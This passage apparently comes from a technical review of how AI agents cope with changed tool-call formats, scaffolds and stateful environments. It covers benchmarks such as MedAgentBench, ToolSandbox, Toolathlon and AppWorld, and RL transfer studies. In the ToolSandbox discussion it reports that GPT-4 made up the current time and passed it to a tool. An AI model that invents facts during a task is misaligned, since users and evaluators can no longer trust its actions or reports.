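| Shell command | `curl "$SERVER/fhir/Observation?code=A1C&patient=S1876702"` | Leaves out the quotation marks |

The last mistake is the hardest to notice because the agent gets no error message. In a shell, an unquoted `&` ends the command, so the server receives a request for HbA1c results with no patient specified and may return other patients' results.

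The application normally builds the MCP message from a function call like the one in the first row, as in Toolathlon, so moving a tool to an MCP server may leave the model's output unchanged.

Formats also differ in how a run ends. With function calling, a reply that contains no call usually counts as the final answer, so an agent that writes an unreadable call can end the run by accident. Other systems require an explicit command, such as `finish([5.4])`, and an agent that has the right number can still fail if it doesn't issue that command correctly.

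### Invalid calls and wrong choices

An agent can fail a run because it made a bad decision, or because it made a good one and expressed it badly. The call-validity rate, which is the share of an agent's calls that the software can read and match to a tool's definition, helps to tell these apart. If a new format lowers both validity and success, the agent is probably struggling to write the calls. If only success falls, the cause is something other than difficulty writing valid calls.

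Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) show both kinds of failure in *Harness Tax for GUI Agents*. They used 55 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate desktop programs, and changed only the interface for mouse and keyboard actions. One interface has a single tool for all actions and gives screen positions on a scale from 0 to 999. The other has separate tools, such as `click` and `drag`, and gives positions in pixels.

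Qwen3.8 Flash Next scored 81.6 with the single tool and 28.9 with the separate tools, while Kimi K3 scored 32.7 and 87.7. Neither interface was harder for both models, and testing with only one would give the wrong ranking of the two models for the other.

With the separate tools, 20 of Qwen's runs ended because it wrote three invalid replies in a row, compared with 2 before. In one of these runs, Qwen had to insert an audio file into a presentation. It wrote the horizontal position as the list `[780]` where the tool required a plain number, and the run ended before it had done anything.

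Invalid calls cannot explain the whole loss, though. Even if all 20 of those runs would otherwise have earned full marks, they account for only 36 of the 53 points. The other 16 or more must come from runs that did not end this way. One possible cause is the change of scale, since an agent that keeps using the old scale makes valid clicks in the wrong place. For example, the position (500, 500) is the middle of the screen on the first interface, but on the second it is well to the left of the middle if the screen is 1,920 pixels wide.

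The validity rate depends on how strictly the software checks each call. For example, a tool's description may require a date in a particular format while its formal definition accepts any text. *Instruction-Following Evaluation in Function Calling for Large Language Models* (Skripko, 2025) introduces a benchmark to test whether models follow such rules.

The software can also misclassify a failure. *AGIBenchmark* (2026) recorded 64 runs of one model as ending with a text reply and no tool call. In 60 of them, the text was a tool call, often incomplete, in a format that the serving software did not recognise, so anyone reading only the recorded reason would wrongly conclude that the model had decided to stop. The same model usually used the right format, writing calls the software could read in 202 of its 277 replies.

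Such slips probably come from training. According to the documentation of SGLang, a program for running models, tool calling may fail if the prompt's structure does not match the one used in training. It also warns that a model heavily trained on JSON, the notation in the first row of the table above, may return to it despite instructions. *Notation Matters* (2026), which tested more compact notations, also found that placing the new notation inside a labelled text field made models go back to JSON.

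Models fix most invalid calls when given an error message. When Zhao and colleagues returned a rejected reply to Qwen3.8 Flash Next with an explanation of the mistake, the model produced a valid reply within three attempts 98.7% of the time. Of the runs with at least one such correction, 54% earned full marks and 38% still scored zero.

### MedAgentBench

*MedAgentBench* (Jiang, Black and colleagues, 2025) is the only benchmark in *DIVE*'s comparison that involves a protocol shift. It consists of 300 tasks written by two physicians and the anonymised records of 100 patients at Stanford, which contain about 785,000 entries.

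The prompt describes nine functions in the JSON format of ordinary function calling. Six search for patients, lab results, vital signs, diagnoses, procedures and prescriptions, and three create new entries. The agent must reply with only a GET request, a POST request or a `finish` command with a list of answers, so it has to translate the functions into web requests. The JSON descriptions may encourage the agent to reply with ordinary function calls, which the benchmark rejects.

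In half of the tasks, the agent only looks things up, such as a patient's average blood glucose over the last day. The other half may require a new entry. In one of these, the agent checks a patient's potassium level and orders a supplement if it is low, at 10 units for every 0.1 below 3.5. For a level of 3.2, it has to work out a dose of 30 units and write the order with the right drug code, patient and date.

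For lookups, a program compares the agent's answer with a reference. For orders and other entries, it checks the content of the POST request against handwritten rules. The agent receives a message that the request succeeded, but the software never sends the request to the server, so the records do not change, although *DIVE* labels the benchmark "stateful". An agent has one attempt at each task and at most eight replies, and it fails the task if any reply is invalid.

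| Model | All tasks | Lookups | Tasks with entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 69.7% | 85.3% | 54.0% |
| GPT-4o | 64.0% | 72.0% | 56.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 62.0% | 52.7% | 71.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 38.3% | 34.0% | 42.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 18.0% | 25.3% | 10.7% |

Nine of the 12 models in the study did better on lookups. Jiang and colleagues suggest that hospitals could therefore start with uses that only retrieve information.

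Some of these scores reflect formatting errors more than medical ability. Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote invalid actions in 54% of cases, often by wrapping a request in a code block. If each case is one task, invalid actions account for 162 of the model's 185 failures. The model could follow the format, since it completed 99% of the one-step tasks, but it completed only 18% of the two-step tasks and 6% of the longer ones.

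That fall is far too steep to come from a small, constant risk of error at each step. Something in particular tasks may have triggered the code blocks. As *PhysicianBench* (2026) points out, the 300 tasks come from only 10 templates. Each template accounts for 30 tasks on average, so a recurring error triggered by one template can lower an agent's score by 10 points.

Another common error was to answer in a sentence. For a patient whose last HbA1c was 5.4%, an agent that replied `FINISH("The last HbA1C value is 5.4%")` failed because the grader accepted only the number, though a doctor would have understood the answer.

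Chen and colleagues report higher scores for models from later in 2025, with 79.3% for Claude-4-Sonnet and 74.8% for Gemini-3-Pro. Newer scores depend on the benchmark's version. According to *Medmarks* (2026), the second version has a revised prompt, tools for arithmetic and formatting, and a memory that adds instructions after each failure. An agent that gets corrections during the test no longer faces an unfamiliar protocol in the same way.

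Qwen3-8B scored 38.4% before training on *DIVE*'s data and 57.3% after SFT and RL, even though every call in that training was a function call. An agent can evidently improve in one format while training in another. EnvScaler-8B, which started from the same model and trained in simulated environments, scored about the same, at 56.6%. WebExplorer-8B, which trained on web research, scored 17.8%. It may have lost the ability to write the requests or to choose them, but the success rate alone isn't enough to tell which.

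MedAgentBench's protocol is also more familiar to models than its label suggests. Models read many web requests in pretraining, so GET and POST are new only relative to *DIVE*'s fine-tuning data.

### The same tasks in two formats

Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *MCP-AgentBench* that ordinary function-calling tests give a misleading picture of how well models use MCP tools. Their example is the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), which Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025) built to check whether models write the right calls. Guo and colleagues note that users seem to prefer Claude 3.7 Sonnet to GPT-4o for complex tool use, while the leaderboard may rank the two quite differently.

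MCP may not be the reason the rankings differ. MCP-AgentBench also has different tasks from BFCL and judges final answers instead of individual calls, and either difference could change the ranking. A test of MCP's effect would give models the same tasks and tools with and without MCP.

MCP-AgentBench, however, compares two ways of writing calls. It has 600 tasks that use 188 tools on 33 MCP servers. Seven models attempted the tasks both with native function calls and with ReAct, in which the model writes its thoughts and actions as ordinary text. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed.

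| Model | ReAct text | Native calls |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 64.7 | 40.2 |
| Kimi K2 | 59.8 | 61.0 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 52.3 | 42.0 |
| o3-mini | 51.2 | 50.0 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 49.2 | 58.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 48.7 | 53.0 |
| GPT-4o | 27.8 | 30.7 |

Qwen3-235B drops from first place to sixth. About four-fifths of its loss comes from tasks that offer tools from several servers, where its average falls from 57% to 17%. Its average on single-server tasks falls only from 72% to 63%. The tasks with several servers also offer many more tools, close to the 128-tool limit of most models, so the format seems to matter more when the tool list is long.

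Guo and colleagues say that Qwen often failed to make a necessary call, which ended the run early. The cause could be a bad decision or the parsing problem that *AGIBenchmark* found. Gemini has no score for native calls because its parser could not read the tool descriptions.

*The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) compared function calls with Python on 309 tasks from version 4 of BFCL. Each of 14 models had to produce the same set of calls in both formats. The averages were almost equal, at 78.6% for function calls and 77.0% for Python, but the underlying results were split.

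| Model | Function calls | Python |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.9% | 55.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.9% | 62.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 79.3% | 55.0% |
| Average of the other 11 | 78.0% | 82.3% |

In programs of more than one line, the three models in the first rows all wrote the two characters `\n`, a code for a line break, where the program needed an actual line break. Python rejected the whole program, even if every call in it was correct. The prompt included a warning about this mistake.

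The Python format was also complicated because the model had to put its program inside a shell command, and that command inside a function call. Each layer has its own rules for quotation marks and line breaks. A system that accepted Python directly might have avoided most of these errors.

Patel and colleagues conclude that newer generations of models cope better with Python. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, is an exception because it makes the mistake and GPT-5-nano, released in August 2025, does not.

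Python did have one clear advantage on tasks that required many separate lookups. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote every function call for up to 70 lookups but never completed a set of 100. In Python it completed all 100, since a short loop can make any number of calls. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 100 in either format.

None of these tasks required the model to use a tool's result, because the functions returned their arguments. When one call depended on another, the Python program could compute the intermediate value itself. The study therefore measures how well models write calls, and an agent that has to react to real results might perform differently.

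A format closer to ordinary language may suit some models better than either. In *Natural Language Tools* (Johnson, Pain and colleagues, 2025), 10 models were 18.4 percentage points more accurate on customer-service and mental-health tasks when they chose tools in plain words than when they used JSON calls.

BFCL's fourth version also tests format sensitivity, according to EvalScope's *BFCL-v4* guide. The leaderboard reports the result separately and leaves it out of the overall score, so a model can rank highly even if it depends on one format.

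### Changing the scaffold

The scaffold determines the call format, what the model is shown and what record it has of earlier steps, so changing it is a broader kind of protocol shift. Zhao and colleagues tested eight models on their 55 desktop tasks with 126 scaffolds, which combined different interfaces, call formats, screenshots and records of earlier steps. The table shows each model's average score and its 10th and 90th percentile scores across its 126 scaffolds.

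| Model | 10th percentile | Average | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 84.3 | 88.3 | 94.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 52.5 | 75.6 | 88.3 |
| Qwen3.8 Flash Next | 49.8 | 72.9 | 86.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 33.0 | 58.3 | 90.5 |

When each model used its best scaffold, Kimi K3 scored highest, at 95.9, but its average across scaffolds was only the sixth highest. A developer who reports results from only one well-chosen scaffold can therefore make a fragile model look like the leader. GPT-6 Astra was less fragile, but its score still fell to 58.0 with its worst scaffold.

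When models could see only the current screenshot, replacing the full record of earlier steps with short summaries lowered every model's average score, by 6.7 to 24.5 points. The calls kept the same format, so syntax did not cause the drop.

MiniMax described a similar problem in 2025. It expected that training an agent on more tools would help it use unfamiliar ones, and benchmark scores did rise at first. But performance would "plummet" when the company moved the model to a different scaffold. MiniMax gave no figures for the drop. Its account suggests that training on more tools has limited benefits, because the model had learned to depend on other features of its surroundings.

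One of those features was its own earlier reasoning. M2 reasons between tool calls and relies on having that reasoning available later, but some popular scaffolds deleted it. MiniMax's *M2.1* (2026) post reports that the deletions lowered M2's scores on several benchmarks, and that the company trained the next version to tolerate them. The post also gives SWE-bench Verified results with three coding scaffolds. These are the developer's own figures, in per cent.

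| Scaffold | MiniMax-M2.1 | MiniMax-M2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 74.0 | 69.2 | 77.2 | 73.1 |
| Droid | 71.3 | 68.1 | 72.3 | 67.0 |
| mini-swe-agent | 67.0 | 61.0 | 70.6 | 60.0 |

MiniMax presents the results as evidence that M2.1 generalises across scaffolds. M2.1 does better than M2 with every scaffold, but it may be just as sensitive to which one is used. The gap between its best and worst scaffold is 7.0 points, compared with 8.2 for M2, and on 500 tasks that 1.2-point difference could easily be chance.

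The scaffolds also rank in the same order for all four models, so Claude Code may help any model more than mini-swe-agent does, whichever scaffold the model was trained with. DeepSeek V3.2 scores 13.1 points lower with mini-swe-agent than with Claude Code, about twice the drop for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Only the difference between these two drops is evidence of a poor fit between a particular model and a scaffold.

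Small changes to keywords made little difference to Lv and colleagues' agents in OpenAgent, perhaps because the new words were close enough to the old ones for the agents to interpret them correctly. But the size of an edit doesn't reliably predict its effect. *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (2026) tested several wordings of a prompt for graph problems, each with its own instruction about the form of the answer. The share of runs in which Qwen2.5-72B called a tool varied by 99 percentage points between wordings. The variation disappeared when the same closing sentence replaced these instructions, so the instruction about the form of the answer had evidently determined whether the model used its tools. For Phi-4, a smaller model, the same substitution only reduced the range from 34 to 31 points.

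Training on several formats may make agents less sensitive to format. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) describes a model trained on tool results in many styles, including XML, code blocks and plain text with various separators. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.8 27B on about 300,000 recorded steps, a tenth of which covered several scaffolds, and its average over the 126 scaffolds rose from 63.2 to 68.3. The baseline is the model before fine-tuning, so ordinary practice at desktop tasks could explain much of the gain.

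## Environments that remember what the agent did

An environment is stateful if an agent's calls can change what later calls return. Suppose the library adds a `reserve_copy` tool, and the agent reserves *Middlemarch* for a reader.

| Step | Call | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `check_catalogue("Middlemarch", "B7")` | 1 copy, on shelf |
| 2 | `reserve_copy("Middlemarch", "B7", "4471")` | Held for card 4471 until Friday |
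| 3 | `check_catalogue("Middlemarch", "B7")` | 0 copies available |

The first and third calls are identical, but they return different results because the second call changed the library's records. If sₜ is the state before call aₜ, the environment returns oₜ = O(sₜ, aₜ) and moves to the state sₜ₊₁ = T(sₜ, aₜ). In a stateless environment, T(s, a) = s for every call, so a repeated or unnecessary lookup only wastes time.

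Once calls can write as well as read, several new things can go wrong.

| What state adds | In the library | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|
| A hidden precondition | `reserve_copy` fails while the reader owes a fine | Tell the reader that the book is unavailable |
| An order of steps | A reader at the limit must drop one reservation before making another | Send both requests at once |
| An irreversible error | A reader who cancels goes to the back of the queue | Cancel before checking that another branch has the book |
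| A side effect | Changing the pick-up branch moves all of the reader's reservations | Leave the other books at the wrong branch |
| An uncertain result | `reserve_copy` saves the reservation but then times out | Reserve a second copy without checking |

### Conditions the agent has to discover

*TOOLSANDBOX* (Lu, Holleis and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark built around hidden preconditions. Its 34 tools cover jobs such as messaging, reminders and device settings. `send_message` works only when cellular service is on, and the agent can't turn the service on while the device is in low battery mode. A user who asks the agent to send a message mentions neither setting. The agent has to try sending the message, read the error, turn off low battery mode, turn on the service, and then remember to send the message.

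The table shows average scores out of 100 for models from 2024. Runs can earn partial credit.

| Model | All scenarios | Scenarios with several tool calls | Scenarios with hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.0 | 80.1 | 84.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 69.2 | 70.0 | 74.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 65.6 | 73.9 | 82.6 |
| GPT-4 | 64.3 | 69.0 | 69.2 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 63.8 | 66.2 | 84.5 |

All eight proprietary models scored at least as well on scenarios with hidden state as on scenarios with several tool calls in general, although Lu and colleagues describe hidden state as a challenge even for the best models. One reason may be that a failed call returns a connection error, which points to the cause. The household simulation ALFWorld is less helpful because it responds to every invalid action with "Nothing happens."

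GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus did worse with hidden state than the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Sonnet. Lu and colleagues found that the larger models tended to send dependent calls in parallel. For example, they would turn on cellular service and send a message at the same time, so the message failed. Parallel calls are good for lookups, where they only save time, but an agent that learned to make them in a stateless environment would have to unlearn the habit in a stateful one.

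Models also lost track of nested conditions and repeated errors they could have avoided. The scores do not reflect this, because the benchmark grades each turn separately.

### Reading before writing

A hidden fact does more damage when no error reveals it. *ACCORD* (Jiang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to order the items on an emailed checklist. The shopping cart already contains three other items from earlier browsing. An agent that places the order without checking the cart buys those three items as well and gets a success message.

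The researchers examined 30 failed runs by GPT-5-mini in AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps. In 11 of them, the agent made a change without first getting the information it needed. For example, when asked to delete a payment card everywhere, it deleted the card from one app and assumed that no other app had stored it. In another 10 runs, the agent had the information but acted against it. The two problems need different remedies. These counts are tentative because the sample is small and a language model labelled the runs.

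ACCORD addresses both by pausing the agent before every write. A second agent reviews the history and can make read-only calls. It then either approves the write or blocks it and returns the conflicting evidence. ACCORD also instructs the main agent to explore before acting. Together, these changes raised GPT-5-mini's success rate on AppWorld's harder tasks from 42.0% to 62.6%. That is close to the 63.1% that Fang and colleagues reported for GPT-5.5 on the same 417 tasks, though with a different scaffold.

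The benefit seems to come from looking at the environment, not just from reconsidering the action. Jiang and colleagues also had the model criticise and revise each proposed write, which lowered GPT-5-mini's success rate on AppWorld's easier tasks from 63.7% to 60.1%.

### Scoring what the agent leaves behind

A test can score lookups by comparing the agent's answer with a reference, but this is not enough when the agent has to change something, because it can claim to have reserved a book without having done so. Benchmarks with stateful environments therefore usually inspect the environment after the run. In AppWorld, a program checks the final database against several handwritten conditions, according to *ProST* (2025), a paper on training small models to work together. Any sequence of calls that satisfies all the conditions passes.

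AppWorld has 750 tasks in 250 scenarios, and a stricter score counts a scenario only if the agent completes all three of its related tasks. Without ACCORD, GPT-5-mini did so for 20.9% of the harder scenarios. Its success rate on individual tasks was 42.0%. If those successes were independent, it would have completed all three tasks in only about 7% of scenarios (0.42³), so its successes are concentrated in certain scenarios.

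In SWE-bench Verified, the state is a software project's code. Each task starts from a version with a real bug, inside a container that isolates it from other tasks. After the agent finishes, the tests that failed because of the bug must pass, and the tests that passed before must still pass. The second requirement catches side effects, such as a repair that breaks another feature, but only where a test covers that feature.

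Gemini-3-Pro, a 2025 model, has the highest score in *DIVE*'s comparison, at 76.2%. Scores on this benchmark often come from the models' developers, as in MiniMax's post. Willison (2026) reports in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* that the benchmark's maintainers have since run the current generation of models themselves with a single scaffold.

The full SWE-bench's 2,294 tasks also come from only 12 projects, and two of these, Django and SymPy, supply 1,236 of the tasks, according to Willison's figures. Verified is a 500-task subset of the same collection. A high score is therefore better evidence that an agent can work on familiar Python projects than that it can handle stateful environments in general, even if the model did not see the repairs in training.

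Inspecting only the final state misses errors that leave no trace. Lu and colleagues therefore score events during the run as well. Milestones are events that must happen, some of them in a fixed order, and minefields are events that must not. A run's score is

score = M₊ × I(M₋ = 0),

where M₊ measures how well the run matches the milestones, M₋ measures how well it matches the minefields, and I is 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. A single forbidden event thus reduces the score to zero. In one scenario, the agent needs the current time but has no tool that supplies it. GPT-4 made up a time and passed it to a tool that calculates the difference between two times. The calculation changed nothing in the environment, so a check of the final state would have found nothing wrong.

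Writing milestones takes detailed knowledge of the tools and many revisions. The benchmark uses GPT-4o to simulate the user, and GPT-4o made a mistake in about 8% of conversations, so agents may have lost some points because of the simulated user's errors.

### Why every run needs a reset

*The Tool Decathlon* (Li, Zhao et al., 2025) presents Toolathlon, a set of 108 tasks that use 604 tools from 32 applications. In one task, the agent downloads students' Python homework from email attachments, runs each program, and enters 10 points in the course software if the program works and 0 if it doesn't. If a student has submitted more than once, only the latest version counts.

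If a tester ran this task twice without restoring the course records, the two runs would not measure the same thing. The second would start with the correct marks already entered, so an agent that did nothing could pass. In a task that sends reminders, messages left by the first run could make a correct second run fail.

Real online services are hard to reset. A realistic Gmail inbox would need messages from hundreds of accounts, and the tester would have to restore it before every run. The researchers therefore replaced some services with similar software on their own machines, such as Poste.io for Gmail and WooCommerce for Shopify. A script prepares the starting state for 72 of the tasks, and each run takes place in its own container. Preparing a task took a graduate student four to six hours on average.

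With resets, repeated trials can show how reliable an agent is. The table gives percentages from three runs of each task.

| Model | Average success | At least one success | Three successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 38.6 | 51.9 | 20.4 |
| GPT-5 | 30.6 | 43.5 | 16.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 20.1 | 27.8 | 12.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.5 | 21.3 | 2.8 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 56 tasks at least once but only 22 every time. This inconsistency matters more when tool calls have lasting effects. A user can repeat a failed search, but if an agent sends the wrong email, starting again in a fresh container won't undo it.

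These results are from October 2025, and current models probably do much better.

### State and length

Stateful tasks are often long, and length alone lowers success when errors compound. A low score on Toolathlon could come from either statefulness or length. The two can occur separately, as in the following examples.

| | Few calls | Many calls |
|---|---|---|
| **Stateless** | *ToolLLM*'s tests, about 1.5 calls on average | The medical task in *DIVE* with 44 calls |
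| **Stateful** | ToolSandbox, 3.8 calls on average | Toolathlon, about 20 turns for Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

Li and colleagues divided Toolathlon's tasks into three equal groups by length, measured as the average number of turns models took. Models generally succeeded less often in the groups with longer tasks. But the middle and longest groups did not differ significantly, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 did better on the longest tasks than on the middle ones.

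This is weaker evidence against the effect of length than it seems. The groups reflect the number of turns models took, not the number the tasks required, so a difficult task would count as short if most models gave up on it early. The researchers suspect that agents often stopped before they had explored enough.

The starting state can also make a task harder without adding any necessary steps. For example, the same request is easier to carry out in a folder with one relevant file than in a folder with ten files, some of them irrelevant. This difficulty comes from how much the environment contains, so it could also arise in a stateless archive.

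A tester could isolate the effect of persistent state by comparing tasks that need the same number of calls. In one version of a ToolSandbox task, the agent would have to change two settings before sending a message. In the other, the settings would already be right, but the agent would have to look up two facts for the message. If agents did worse on the first version, the number of calls could not explain the difference.

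*DIVE* suggests that agents can improve somewhat in stateful environments without practicing in them. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B almost entirely on lookups and calculations. After SFT and RL, its score rose from 10.8% to 18.3% on SWE-bench Verified and from 0.9% to 8.3% on Toolathlon. These gains could come from better planning or more reliable tool calls, which help whether or not the environment keeps state.

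### Training in one environment and testing in others

An agent that learns a skill in one stateful environment may not be able to use it in another. *DIVE*'s environment factor cannot capture this problem, because it records only whether an environment keeps state. It would show no shift for an agent that trained in a simulated household and then worked in a simulated laboratory, since both keep state.

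Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, a study from Meta, trained Llama-3.1-8B by RL in one of four environments and tested it in the other three:

- **WebShop:** the agent finds a product that matches a description in a simulated online shop.
- **Sokoban:** it pushes a box to a target on a grid, where a bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable.
- **ALFWorld:** it does household tasks.
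- **SciWorld:** it carries out experiments in a simulated laboratory.

The original model almost never succeeded in SciWorld, so the researchers first gave it SFT on expert runs from SciWorld and on its own runs from ALFWorld and WebShop. The table shows the changes, in percentage points, after the 150 steps of RL that followed. The last column is the average over the other three environments.

| Training environment | Characters in an average state | Average steps per run | Change in the training environment | Change in the others |
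|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | +20.2 | −2.2 |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | +35.7 | −3.7 |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | +28.7 | −4.7 |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | +60.6 | −6.7 |

All 12 scores outside the training environments fell, so better transfer here means only a smaller drop. Liu and colleagues connect smaller drops with two properties of the training environment. One is how much information its states contain, which they measure by the length of the text describing a state. The other is how much planning it requires, which they measure by the number of steps in a run, counting each failed run as 50 steps.

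There is very little evidence for this pattern because it comes from just four environments. Only ALFWorld has much shorter states than the others, and only WebShop has much shorter runs. The researchers call the evidence indicative rather than conclusive.

A simpler explanation for the results in the table could also be that an agent forgets more when it learns more about its training environment. To test this, Liu and colleagues trained longer in Sokoban, until the gain there reached 68.4 points, more than the gain in ALFWorld. The average loss elsewhere grew to 4.7 points, still less than the 6.7 points lost after training in ALFWorld. The amount learned seems to matter, but it does not explain the whole difference.

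Realism did not predict transfer. ALFWorld is a realistic household, SciWorld is a laboratory, and Sokoban is a box puzzle. ALFWorld resembles SciWorld far more than Sokoban does, yet the model scored 10.0% in SciWorld after training in ALFWorld and 13.0% after training in Sokoban. Sokoban's advantage disappeared with the longer training, which left the model at 9.7%, so ALFWorld was no better as preparation for SciWorld, but not clearly worse.

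### Adding irrelevant details

Liu and colleagues then changed the amount of information directly. In half of the training runs, they added details that had nothing to do with the goal. For example, a household agent asked to slice an apple might also read that the wall is blue. The goals, actions and rewards stayed the same.

They tried this with ALFWorld, WebShop and Sokoban as training environments and with two starting models. The second starting model had a short period of RL in WebShop in place of SFT. In all six comparisons, the combined score in the other environments was higher with the added details, by between 6% and 33%. (For the second starting model, the paper reports gains of 33–43%, but its own scores imply 20–30%.)

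Of the 15 individual scores behind these comparisons, 11 rose, 3 fell and 1 stayed the same. Only one ended up higher than before RL. The added details therefore mostly limited the damage from narrow training.

The experiment is better evidence than the comparison of four environments because it changes the states but keeps the tasks the same. But the added text makes states more varied as well as longer, and either change could have helped. Some additions could also give the agent direct practice for the test, as in the paper's example of a household monitor that displays a page from WebShop.

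Written reasoning also helped in some pairs of environments, but not all. After training in ALFWorld, the SFT model scored 30.5% in WebShop when it reasoned step by step and 1.0% when it did not.

### A second study with different results

Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) used a similar design in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, with two sizes of Qwen2.5 and five environments: WebShop, ALFWorld, SearchQA (answering questions with a search engine), TextCraft (making items as in the game Minecraft) and BabyAI (moving objects in a grid world).

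RL raised scores in the training environment by an average of 51 points for the 3-billion-parameter model and 41 points for the 7-billion-parameter one. In the other environments, scores rose by only 3.3 and 3.4 points, whereas Liu and colleagues found losses. The two studies share two pairs of environments, and the table gives scores before and after RL.

| Trained in, tested in | Llama 8B after SFT (Liu) | Qwen 3B (Xi) | Qwen 7B (Xi) |
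|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, WebShop | 38.3 → 30.5 | 15.3 → 21.9 | 28.6 → 34.3 |
| WebShop, ALFWorld | 21.9 → 17.0 | 13.2 → 23.1 | 26.6 → 24.1 |

The studies may use different scoring, so only the directions of change are comparable. The disagreement may have more to do with the difference between Llama and Qwen, or between the training settings, than with Llama's earlier practice in both environments. That practice could have given Llama more to forget, but Liu and colleagues' other starting model had no added practice in ALFWorld, and its score there fell even further after training in WebShop, from 25.8% to 10.8%.

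Xi and colleagues' results also show that it is risky to rank training environments by testing only one model. Training on TextCraft lowered the smaller Qwen model's scores in other environments by an average of 0.7 points, the worst result of any training environment, but raised the larger model's scores by an average of 6.7 points, the best result.

Training on BabyAI had similarly inconsistent effects. It lowered the larger model's WebShop score from 28.6 to 10.3 but raised the smaller model's from 15.3 to 28.4. Xi and colleagues attribute the drop to the agent coming to depend on the list of available actions that BabyAI provides at every step. Dependence on the list cannot be the whole explanation, because the smaller model improved after the same training.

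SearchQA is the closest of the five to a stateless environment, because a search does not change what the next search returns. For the larger model, training on SearchQA raised the WebShop score from 28.6 to 47.1 and lowered the ALFWorld score from 26.6 to 16.8. Both test environments keep state, but WebShop also rewards good search queries. Transfer may therefore depend more on whether the training and test environments require similar skills than on whether both keep state.

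A language model also sorted the agents' failures by cause. In WebShop, contradictions and forgotten steps accounted for 4.3% of failures by agents trained there and 21.9% of failures by agents trained elsewhere. The agents trained elsewhere repeated finished steps or forgot results they already had. Unfamiliar environments may thus make it harder for an agent to keep track of its own actions, a skill that stateful environments require.

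Training in several environments is a partial remedy. Xi and colleagues trained the larger model in one environment and then another, for all 20 ordered pairs. It learned the second about as well as a model trained only there, and its score in the first never fell by more than 9.3 points. For example, its WebShop score was 86.5 before further training in TextCraft and 86.3 afterwards.

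## General tools against specialised tools: what tiers show

With five labels for each of ten benchmarks, it is hard to see whether an agent does worse as its tests move further from its training. Grouping benchmarks at a similar distance into tiers makes this easier, because a tester can compare the average for each tier. Of Chen and colleagues' three tiers, only L1 uses tasks from their own generator. L2 and L3 differ in whether the tools are general, such as web search, or built for one kind of work.

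"General" and "specialised" describe what a tool is for, not whether the agent has seen it before. In these ten benchmarks the two distinctions coincide, because all the general tools were in the training pool and every L3 benchmark has new tools. But a benchmark could also test specialised tools that the agent has already seen. For example, handwritten questions about drug classes might require the drug-database tools from *DIVE*'s own pool. Such a benchmark would not fit any of the tiers. A drop from L2 to L3 could therefore come from specialised tools, from new tools, or from the changes of environment and protocol that also first appear in L3.

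### The main results

The table gives success rates in per cent. All the 8B agents started from Qwen3-8B. WebExplorer-8B was trained on web research, SWE-Dev-8B on software engineering, and EnvScaler-8B in simulated applications. DIVE-8B was trained to imitate runs of the larger model GPT-OSS-120B.

| Benchmark | Qwen3-8B | DIVE-8B, SFT | DIVE-8B, SFT and RL | WebExplorer-8B | SWE-Dev-8B | EnvScaler-8B | GPT-OSS-120B | Gemini-3-Pro |
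|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **L1:** DIVE-Eval | 13.0 | 35.4 | 42.5 | 19.1 | 13.8 | 15.4 | 40.5 | 45.3 |
| GAIA | 22.4 | 49.3 | 61.2 | 50.0 | 23.2 | 25.8 | 66.0 | 80.3 |
| HLE | 6.4 | 13.8 | 17.8 | 17.3 | 6.9 | 2.8 | 19.0 | 42.9 |
| BrowseComp | 1.3 | 12.9 | 16.4 | 15.7 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 27.0 | 49.0 |
| xbench-DeepSearch | 24.0 | 50.2 | 58.1 | 53.7 | 31.6 | 45.7 | 69.5 | 76.0 |
| FinSearchComp (T2) | 28.6 | 62.1 | 67.3 | 35.9 | 30.5 | 40.7 | 61.0 | 70.6 |
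| FinSearchComp (T3) | 7.1 | 33.0 | 37.3 | 18.1 | 3.6 | 10.8 | 22.0 | 52.4 |
| **L2 average** | 15.0 | 36.9 | 43.0 | 31.8 | 16.2 | 21.3 | 44.1 | 61.9 |
| Finance Agent Benchmark | 2.0 | 28.0 | 34.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 14.0 | 34.0 | 39.0 |
| MedAgentBench | 38.4 | 50.2 | 57.3 | 17.8 | 14.2 | 56.6 | 64.3 | 74.8 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 10.8 | 13.2 | 18.3 | 7.0 | 19.5 | 11.5 | 62.0 | 76.2 |
| Toolathlon | 0.9 | 4.7 | 8.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 2.2 | 9.8 | 36.4 |
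| **L3 average** | 13.0 | 24.0 | 29.5 | 7.3 | 9.2 | 21.1 | 42.5 | 56.6 |

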